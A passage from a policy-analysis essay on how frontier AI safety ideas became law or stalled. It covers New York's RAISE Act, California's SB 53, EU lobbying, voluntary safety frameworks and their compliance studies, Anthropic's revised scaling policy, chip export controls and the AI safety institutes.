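The second round of cuts came from the governor's office. A New York governor can use "chapter amendments" to negotiate changes with legislative leaders before signing a bill (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul's first proposal would have replaced the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She wrote in her signing memorandum that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements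 for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 and the rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, restored the 72-hour deadline and required developers to explain in detail how they handle risks. The rewritten law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay for it. They may not operate a frontier model in New York without paying their share and filing a disclosure statement. This last requirement resembles registration, although the office does not judge whether the model is safe.

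Culpepper's argument about public attention fits New York fairly well, because the companies made their largest gains in a private negotiation after the public votes. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill in polls and that 73 of the 79 letters to legislators backed it. The companies also campaigned publicly, and one industry group spent more than $100,000 on advertisements and sent many text messages against the bill. Supporters and opponents of the bill both helped raise money for Hochul. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that attracted AI experts and brought in nearly $250,000 for her, and technology investors who opposed the bill helped her raise more.

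SB 1047 fits Culpepper's argument less well, because companies defeated the entire bill despite national and international press coverage. Culpepper could reply that heavy coverage does not mean voters cared, and that few were likely to choose a governor because of an AI bill. That is probably true, but testing it would require a separate measure of how much voters cared.

### What cost explains and what it misses

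In both states, the clauses that survived mostly require paperwork. Legislators or governors removed the bans on unsafe releases, the largest penalties, the audits and California's shutdown requirement, all of which could have cost companies more than paperwork does. Cost to incumbents therefore explains the removals quite well.

Whistleblower protection fits this explanation poorly, because it was one of the least costly clauses in either state, yet New York removed it and California narrowed it. California's trade groups objected that SB 53 would create special employment law for one industry and that terms like "substantial danger" were too subjective. They may have had other reasons, such as keeping control of confidential information. Losing that control could count as a cost, but if "cost" includes everything a company dislikes, the explanation becomes circular. It is more useful if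 cost means money, delay and loss of control over release.

Illinois enacted an audit requirement a year after California and New York had dropped theirs. The developers were largely the same and the expense would have been similar in each state, so something other than cost must explain why Illinois went further. At most, cost can explain why audit requirements were so hard to pass in California and New York.

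Industry also lost several arguments over SB 53. The committee's analysis quotes a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They also opposed quarterly summaries of risks from models that developers use internally. The final statute has no correction period and still requires the summaries, although developers may propose a different reasonable schedule.

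The same letter argued that the law should cover small developers of powerful models as well as large ones, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. The expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Legislators instead raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. This protected smaller developers but did not help the largest ones, so legislators were not simply trying to cut incumbents' costs.

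### The European fight over general-purpose models

The EU's dispute over general-purpose models shows that a company can have structural power before it is large. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, focused on uses such as hiring and medical devices and set no specific duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament proposed binding duties for developers of these models. American companies had been lobbying against strict treatment of general-purpose systems since 2022.

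In November 2023, weeks before negotiations ended, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two start-ups, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had urged their governments to resist the Parliament's approach. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products built on models instead of the models. The company was a few months old, but Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was an adviser and shareholder.

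French and German leaders wanted European companies that could compete with American ones, and they worried that regulation would prevent this. The start-ups' power came from the investment and jobs that governments hoped they would bring later. Lobbying budgets can't explain this episode, since Google and Microsoft had far more money than Mistral. But Cédric O's connections also gave Mistral good access, which makes it hard to separate the influence of access from that of expected investment and jobs.

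The start-ups won only part of what they wanted. The December 2023 agreement included binding duties for all general-purpose models, mainly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, with exemptions for some open-source models. Models above the EU's compute threshold also need evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity protections. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which led some members of the European Parliament to ask whether American companies had benefited from the argument for European champions. The timing made the question reasonable but doesn't show that Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf.

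In *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2024), Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith used responses to public consultations to compare businesses' views with those of other non-state actors, such as NGOs and universities. All types of respondent expressed some concern about AI and supported some form of regulation. But businesses worried less about AI's harms and preferred looser rules than the other respondents did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

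That last finding fits the positions of France and Germany, where domestic AI companies had more to lose. But the study measures preferences, not influence, and people who answer a consultation are not a random sample. It does suggest that disputes are usually about how strict the rules should be, since few companies oppose all regulation.

### Lobbying totals

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles American lobbying disclosures, counted 648 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent $24.4 million in 2024. These company totals cover lobbying on every issue, so most of Meta's spending may have had nothing to do with AI safety.

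The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory used the EU's Transparency Register to estimate that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. The register relies on companies' own declarations, and the total covers much more than AI.

Federal lobbying figures leave out spending in state capitals, where most of the binding American rules originated. They also don't show what a company asked for. According to the San Francisco Public Press, California records show that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53, which it endorsed. Adding up industry spending on the bill would combine this money with what the bill's opponents spent.

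### When companies ask for regulation

The cost explanation predicts that companies will support rules that cost them little, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits that prediction. In the letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the company wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. It added that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A rule like this costs a company little if it already complies, and protects it from rivals that might stop complying.

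Some critics treat industry support as a form of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Large companies can spread the expense of lawyers and compliance staff over more revenue, so even a rule meant to improve safety may help them against smaller rivals. This concern is plausible for licensing, which OpenAI requested in 2023, but it fits SB 53 poorly because the law places its main duties on the largest developers and exempts smaller ones.

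A second version of the charge is that companies support a weak law to prevent a stronger one. New York provides better evidence for this, since Hochul used California's text to replace stricter provisions. Bores told reporters that some people in the industry had claimed SB 53 was "the ceiling on AI safety" (Route Fifty). If that was their plan, it only partly worked, because New York kept a shorter reporting deadline and Illinois later added audits.

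The charge of capture is hard to test if opposing a law and supporting it both count as evidence that companies are protecting their profits. A fairer test is whether a company backs rules that would be expensive for it. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It gave qualified support to SB 1047, which included audits and large penalties, but only after Wiener had weakened the bill. A year later, in its letter supporting SB 53, it criticised the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates".

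## Whether companies can adopt the idea voluntarily first

When California made safety frameworks compulsory in 2025, most of the largest AI developers had already published one. If this early adoption is why the requirement passed, we should expect other ideas that one company can try alone to also become common practice before they become law.

### The steps from a draft to a law

In its complete form, the route from voluntary practice to law has five steps:

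1. A nonprofit drafts a practice. Companies then have a working text instead of a general principle. The idea stops here if no company wants to go first.
2. One developer adopts it, which shows that the practice is feasible. It can stop here if rivals think the practice would put them at a disadvantage.
3. Rivals copy it. There is now a group of companies that already comply and have less reason to oppose a rule, although they may copy only the cheap parts.
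4. Governments endorse it. They can set a deadline and bring in companies that had held back, but they may also decide that promises are enough.
5. A law makes it compulsory and adds penalties. The law may never pass, or it may cover only what most companies already do.

The nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed "responsible scaling policies", an early name for frontier safety frameworks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presents them as a first step that companies could take themselves and as a testbed for later standards, audits and regulation. METR edited the text in October 2023, a month after publication, because some readers feared it would seem to offer the policies as a substitute for regulation.

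These policies are conditional promises. A developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and says in advance what protections it will need if the tests find it. For example, METR thought that if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer should have to reliably prevent users from getting that help before deploying the model, even internally. METR also thought the developer should stop developing models with such capabilities until its security was good enough to prevent their theft.

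METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because a company would stop only if its tests found danger. The six-month pause required everyone to agree that the danger was already serious enough to justify stopping.

### How the frameworks spread

| Date | Event | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | 7, later 16 |
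| September 2023 | First frontier safety framework | 1 |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16, later 20 |
| August 2025 | First signatories of the EU Code of Practice | 26 |
| December 2025 | METR's count of published frameworks | 12 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect in California | Compulsory for large developers |

The actual sequence was less tidy than the five steps. The White House obtained its commitments before any framework existed. Companies promised, among other things, to test their models, protect model weights and help users identify AI-generated content, and said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. Drafting a framework and first adopting one also happened almost together. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), Anthropic developed its policy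 with METR and published it shortly before METR published its general proposal.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks by May 2024. On 21 May, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had made the same promises at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the main ones. Each company would publish a framework before the next summit in early 2025, say which risks it would consider intolerable, and "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below that level. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

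Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) appeared after the Seoul summit, so a government deadline seems to have led more companies to publish than their rivals' example did. But eight of the 20 eventual signatories had still not published a frontier safety framework. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these included Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and three Chinese companies. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on devices.

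Some companies also left out demanding parts of the original idea. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws then made frameworks compulsory for large developers. Frameworks under California's law must cover risk thresholds, safeguards, internal governance, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, among other subjects, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Anthropic's policy already covered most of these subjects. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own and helped inform the laws. The company has an interest in saying so, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and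 the EU.

### The EU Code of Practice

In the EU, the law came before the voluntary text. The AI Act of 2024 placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice followed in July 2025 to explain how they could comply. Thirteen independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, who must write a framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

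Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. Those that don't sign have to prove compliance in another way and don't get the legal certainty that signatories do, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

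About 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", and no Chinese company signed (TechInformed). The European Commission's list of full signatories has changed since then, from 28 names in an earlier version to 21 in a later one, but the changes involve small organisations, not the leading developers.

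Mistral and IBM both signed the Code, although neither had published the kind of framework they promised in Seoul. The legal advantages of signing may have persuaded them where their public promise had not. This is only suggestive, because only signatories with sufficiently advanced models must write a framework, and the Code requires them to give it to the EU's AI Office, not to publish it.

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

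### How well companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time and settled their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

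The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. If so, much of the apparent compliance would have happened without the commitments.

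Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its individual scores are too low to produce that figure.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The high average for labelling AI-generated content, 92%, is also misleading, because companies that made no audio or images received full marks.

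The Seoul frameworks do worse against a more demanding standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

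The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger risk management, and a different group might have chosen easier criteria. They also graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what companies do. Their more specific findings depend less on the scoring. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

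### When voluntary adherence spreads and when it collapses

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) used game theory to study when people will follow voluntary rules for AI. They mainly had researchers in mind, but the model also works for companies.

Each member of a group of size N starts with wealth b. Following the rule costs a fraction c of that wealth. The rule succeeds if at least a fraction p* of the group follows it. If it fails, then with probability r everyone loses a fraction m of their wealth. Both r and m represent what members believe about the danger, which may be wrong. The expected payoffs are:

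- If the rule succeeds, a member who follows it gets b(1 − c) and one who ignores it gets b.
- If the rule fails, a member who follows it gets b(1 − rm − c) and one who ignores it gets b(1 − rm).

Suppose there are five companies, each with 100 units of wealth. Following the rule costs 10 units, three companies must follow it for it to succeed, and failure would cost each company an expected 50 units. One company's payoff then depends on the other four:

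| Others who follow the rule | Payoff from following | Payoff from ignoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 |
| 3 or 4 | 90 | 100 |

A company gains from following the rule only when exactly two others follow it, because its own choice then decides whether the rule succeeds. If each of the four others follows with probability x, the chance that exactly two do is 6x²(1 − x)². The company gains on average when that chance is above 20%, which happens when x is between about 24% and 76%. If fewer than about 24% of companies follow the rule at the start, adherence collapses. If more do, adherence tends to settle at about 76%, because beyond that point companies do better by leaving the effort to others.

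Now suppose there are 20 companies, at least 12 must follow the rule for it to work, and the costs are the same. The chance that exactly 11 of the other 19 follow it is never more than about 18%, so a company never gains on average by following it. This is why LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with small groups. In their simulations, members tend to copy those who are doing better and sometimes experiment at random. Members are more likely to follow the rule when doing so costs little, the group is small, and they believe that failure is likely and harmful.

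They also warn against bundling many proposals together, though they argue this from logic and did not simulate it. Anyone who accepts a package has to accept every part of it, so a package can't be more acceptable than its least popular part. If 80% of companies would accept each of three unrelated rules, only about 51% would accept all three (0.8³). xAI, for example, signed only part of the EU Code, and might have signed nothing if it had been forced to choose between all three chapters and none. But bundling can help if one part of a package compensates companies for another, as legal certainty does in the Code.

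The model leaves out competition for customers, which would make following a rule more expensive when rivals ignore it. It also assumes that everyone who promises to follow the rule does so, which the compliance studies contradict. Furthermore, AI companies don't know how much effort would prevent a disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes experiments based on climate change in which people with this uncertainty stopped cooperating, even if they wanted to cooperate.

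A law can solve the problem in the model by changing the payoffs. In the example above, if a company is certain to be fined more than 10 units for ignoring the rule, it does better by following the rule, whatever the others do.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, removed that language. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

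Anthropic gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Second, the federal government had turned toward competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections that future models would need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

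These reasons fit the model well. The cost of following the rule was rising, companies disagreed about the danger, and one company's restraint would achieve little if others continued. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already introduced against biological and chemical weapons, which it said it had done at reasonable cost.

The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that the first version had an exception for extreme emergencies. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. METR had proposed a similar exception in 2023, on condition that the company openly admit its scaling was no longer safe.

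Williams and Freund criticised the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

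The episode also shows that only part of the voluntary practice became law. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. Two months later, it could drop the pause commitment because SB 53 does not require a framework to include a pause.

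### Whether voluntary practice prevents regulation

A rival view is that companies adopt voluntary rules to avoid binding ones. Britain's experience provides some support for it. After the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The month before, Politico had reported that three of the four developers that promised Britain access to models before release had not yet provided it. Britain still has no law on frontier models.

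In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compare the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, the AI Act and the Code of Practice, coding each text for features such as the risks it describes and who it treats as responsible for managing them. They repeat earlier criticism that the guidelines reflected industry pressure to avoid binding rules, and argue that the Code makes large technology companies partners in their own regulation. Comparing the texts can show how the EU divides responsibility, but not whether it would have adopted stricter rules without the Code. The Code can't have prevented the AI Act, which was already law.

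Three states require frontier safety frameworks, which companies had already adopted voluntarily. This is evidence against the view that voluntary adoption mainly prevents regulation. It is more plausible that voluntary adoption makes a law more likely to pass but limits what the law requires. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, much as they did before, and audits, which most developers had not adopted, were dropped from the bill.

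### The twelve ideas

The table sorts the ideas by whether one company could adopt them on its own, without a new law. Government testing counts as a yes because a single developer can volunteer its model once a government offers the service.

| Idea | Could one company adopt it alone? | Outcome, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | Yes | Binding rule |
| Incident reporting with whistleblower protection | Yes | Binding rule |
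| Third-party audits | Yes | Binding rule, from 2028 |
| Government testing before release | Yes, with a willing government | Voluntary practice |
| Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers | Yes | Not taken up |
| Government AI safety institutes | No | Voluntary practice |
| Compute thresholds | No | Binding rule |
| Chip export controls | No | Binding rule |
| Developer liability | No | Not taken up |
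| Licensing | No | Not taken up |
| A six-month pause | No | Not taken up |
| A new international agency | No | Not taken up |

Some of these judgements are debatable. One developer could pause by itself, for example, but the open letter asked all key developers to pause. One chipmaker could also refuse to sell to China, although Chinese buyers could then buy from its competitors.

Four of the five ideas that a single company could adopt succeeded to some degree, compared with three of the seven that no single company could adopt. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small for twelve hand-picked cases. Governments created safety institutes, compute thresholds and export controls without waiting for companies to try them, so companies could not prevent these measures by declining to go first.

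Know-your-customer rules are the opposite case. Any cloud company could have checked its own customers, but those who disliked the checks could have gone to another provider. The first company to act might therefore have lost business without making anyone safer.

The prediction that ideas become common practice before they become law fits the evidence less well than the prediction about success. Reporting to government was still rare when states began writing their laws. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found evidence that only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public safety information with the US government. Illinois enacted its audit requirement before the leading companies agreed, in December 2026, to hire outside auditors. Of the twelve ideas, only frontier safety frameworks clearly became common practice first and law later.

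## Whether an existing institution can carry the idea

Governments made existing organisations responsible for both safety institutes and chip export controls. An idea may therefore succeed because it has an institutional host, meaning an existing body with the authority, staff and willingness to carry it out. It may stall if someone has to create such a body first.

### What a host provides

Creating a federal regulator in the United States requires an act of Congress. Legislators have to agree on its powers, budget, leadership and oversight committees, and opponents can attack any of these. An existing agency has a budget, lawyers and people who know how to write rules. If its statute is broad enough to cover the new task, officials can act without another vote.

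Political scientists call the addition of new rules or tasks to an existing institution "institutional layering". In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argue that layering is likely when defenders of an institution can protect its old rules but can't stop others from adding new ones.

Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, connect institutions to multiple streams theory. They argue that institutions filter proposals by distributing resources among specialists, influencing what those specialists prefer and determining where they work. Whether a proposal looks feasible would then depend partly on which agencies a country has. Their article draws on existing case studies to guide later research, so it doesn't measure how strong the filter is.

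Layering has become riskier in the United States. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted in 2023 that Congress often passes broad laws and leaves the details to agencies, while the Supreme Court has been limiting what agencies may do. In June 2024 the Court ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, which makes it harder for an agency to apply an old statute to AI. Congress is poorly equipped to write the details itself. In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center cites, 81% of senior congressional staff called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, but 24% were very satisfied with their access.

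### Subsystem shopping

A host institution also comes with a policy subsystem, including its usual lobbyists and party divisions. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, argue that advocates can engage in "subsystem shopping", choosing among subsystems when an issue is new and has no obvious home. This means choosing what sort of issue AI is, such as an education issue or a policing issue, whereas venue shopping means choosing which institution will decide.

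In December 2021, researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 American state legislators. Only about 2% took part, for a total of 129 responses from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all legislators. The researchers also studied the votes and testimony behind AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

The survey found agreement on general questions. About 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about methods. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing government's capacity and expertise in AI. This last gap matters most here because creating a new agency would be a large increase in capacity.

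The clearest example of subsystem shopping is Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment software, which helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents disputed that bias was a problem, supporters dropped the requirement and focused on transparency. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid programme, and this testimony helped turn a criminal justice bill into one about government technology. The bill passed unanimously. The bail industry had also worked hard for it because the software threatened its business.

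The other cases show how agreement broke down:

- Illinois legislators from both parties voted in 2019 to make employers notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race.
- Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other.
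- Colorado's 2022 limits on facial recognition won some Republican votes. The bill covered schools as well as police, and six academics testified for it.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that bipartisanship narrowed because AI became attached to issues that already divided the parties, lobbying became better coordinated, and legislators moved from mild measures such as notices to more demanding ones. They suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak law as a first step and Republicans accepted it to avoid a stronger one.

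Illinois is good evidence for the point about more demanding measures, because the state and subject stayed the same while the requirement changed. The evidence on lobbying is weaker, because the survey and cases end in 2022 and much of the change came later. Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they can't show that a bad choice of subsystem ever defeated a bill.

If they are right, an existing institution can help an idea by placing it where the political parties already share a concern, which has little to do with the institution's budget or staff. Export controls put AI chips into a policy subsystem where both parties worry about China, whereas a new domestic regulator would have put frontier models into an old dispute about the size of government.

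### Chip export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave it permanent authority to do this. Its control list covers more than 3,000 items, according to LawAI. When the Biden administration decided to restrict advanced AI chips in October 2022, BIS could add them to the list and require a licence for sales to China. Khan's 2019 proposal was aimed at an office that already licensed dual-use exports.

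The controls have since been tightened and loosened several times. The table lists some of the bureau's main actions.

| Date | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment sold to China | In force, with many changes |
| January 2024 | Proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies | No final rule |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
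| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China | In force |
| March 2026 | Draft rule requiring American approval for AI chip exports to any country | Withdrawn |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | In force |

The AI Diffusion Rule shows that a host institution can decline to enforce a finished rule. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last week. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months, and the law firm Pillsbury warned that it remained legally in effect, so companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take.

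The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its policy further in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began reviewing licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Two months later the administration withdrew its draft of a worldwide permit rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

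By contrast, the rule of November 2026 addressed an old gap in which a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could often rent time on one in another country. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to give BIS authority over remote access, but in March the bill was still in a Senate committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored the Senate version, said BIS had no authority to require a licence for such access.

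BIS regulated the chips instead of access to them. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, because the 2018 act let the bureau skip the usual public comment period.

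This is the best example of what a host institution can offer, since officials did in days much of what Congress had not done in months. It also shows the legal risk, as Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier cloud arrangements "contestable".

The political will came from elsewhere in the government, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Outside pressure had been growing too. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, after which some of the chips may have ended up in China.

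### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States both put their AI safety institutes inside existing organisations. The British government set up an AI taskforce in its science and technology department in 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States placed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute for 2024.

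As a host, the British taskforce had money, a direct connection to the prime minister and freedom to recruit researchers from AI companies. NIST had technical credibility and long experience of working with industry, but far less money for this task. Both institutes relied on voluntary agreements to take part in testing before release.

In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, presented the change as a move away from regulation, and made it industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing.

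A later American name change probably means less. Under an executive order, federal agencies now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and the centre's present name uses the new term.

### Licensing without a licensing office

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023 but no obvious institution to run it. At the Senate hearing in May, Altman wanted a new agency to grant and withdraw licences, while Montgomery of IBM preferred to build on existing regulators. In July, "Frontier AI Regulation" also discussed stronger powers for supervisory authorities. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced models. The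 framework was a short outline that left most of the body's design for later.

Advocates who drafted a model federal bill were repeatedly asked which department would run their proposed office, so they studied how the departments were organised and talked to NIST employees. They learned that NIST, which doesn't regulate companies, had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules, although it looked like a natural home for the office, particularly once it had the safety institute. They concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues proposed such an office in December 2024, shortly before that Congress ended.

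This is the advocates' account, and other NIST officials might have answered differently. But NIST had good reason to be reluctant, because companies share information with it partly on the understanding that it won't punish them. Researchers couldn't have learned this from an organisation chart, so those who design a policy without talking to the institution they want to host it can easily choose the wrong institution.

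In a memo on existing legal authorities, LawAI concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. It found the export regulations and the Defense Production Act the most promising existing authorities to build on. In theory, a president could use the act to reserve scarce chips for developers that met licensing conditions. LawAI considered this unlikely, because no president had used the act's power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War. Biden used a different part of the act, which had mostly served for one-off surveys of industry, to collect reports on large training runs.

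Export controls already required licences for AI hardware. This suggests that American politicians can accept licensing in AI when an office exists to issue the licences. The comparison is imperfect because export licences restrict sales to foreign buyers, while a frontier licence would restrict what American companies do at home.

Later bills provide a better test because they relied on existing departments. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for a compulsory evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, which has national laboratories and long experience with nuclear weapons. The federal bills of 2026 would give new powers to the Commerce Department. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, so the lack of an existing institution can't be the only obstacle to strict federal rules.

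### An international agency

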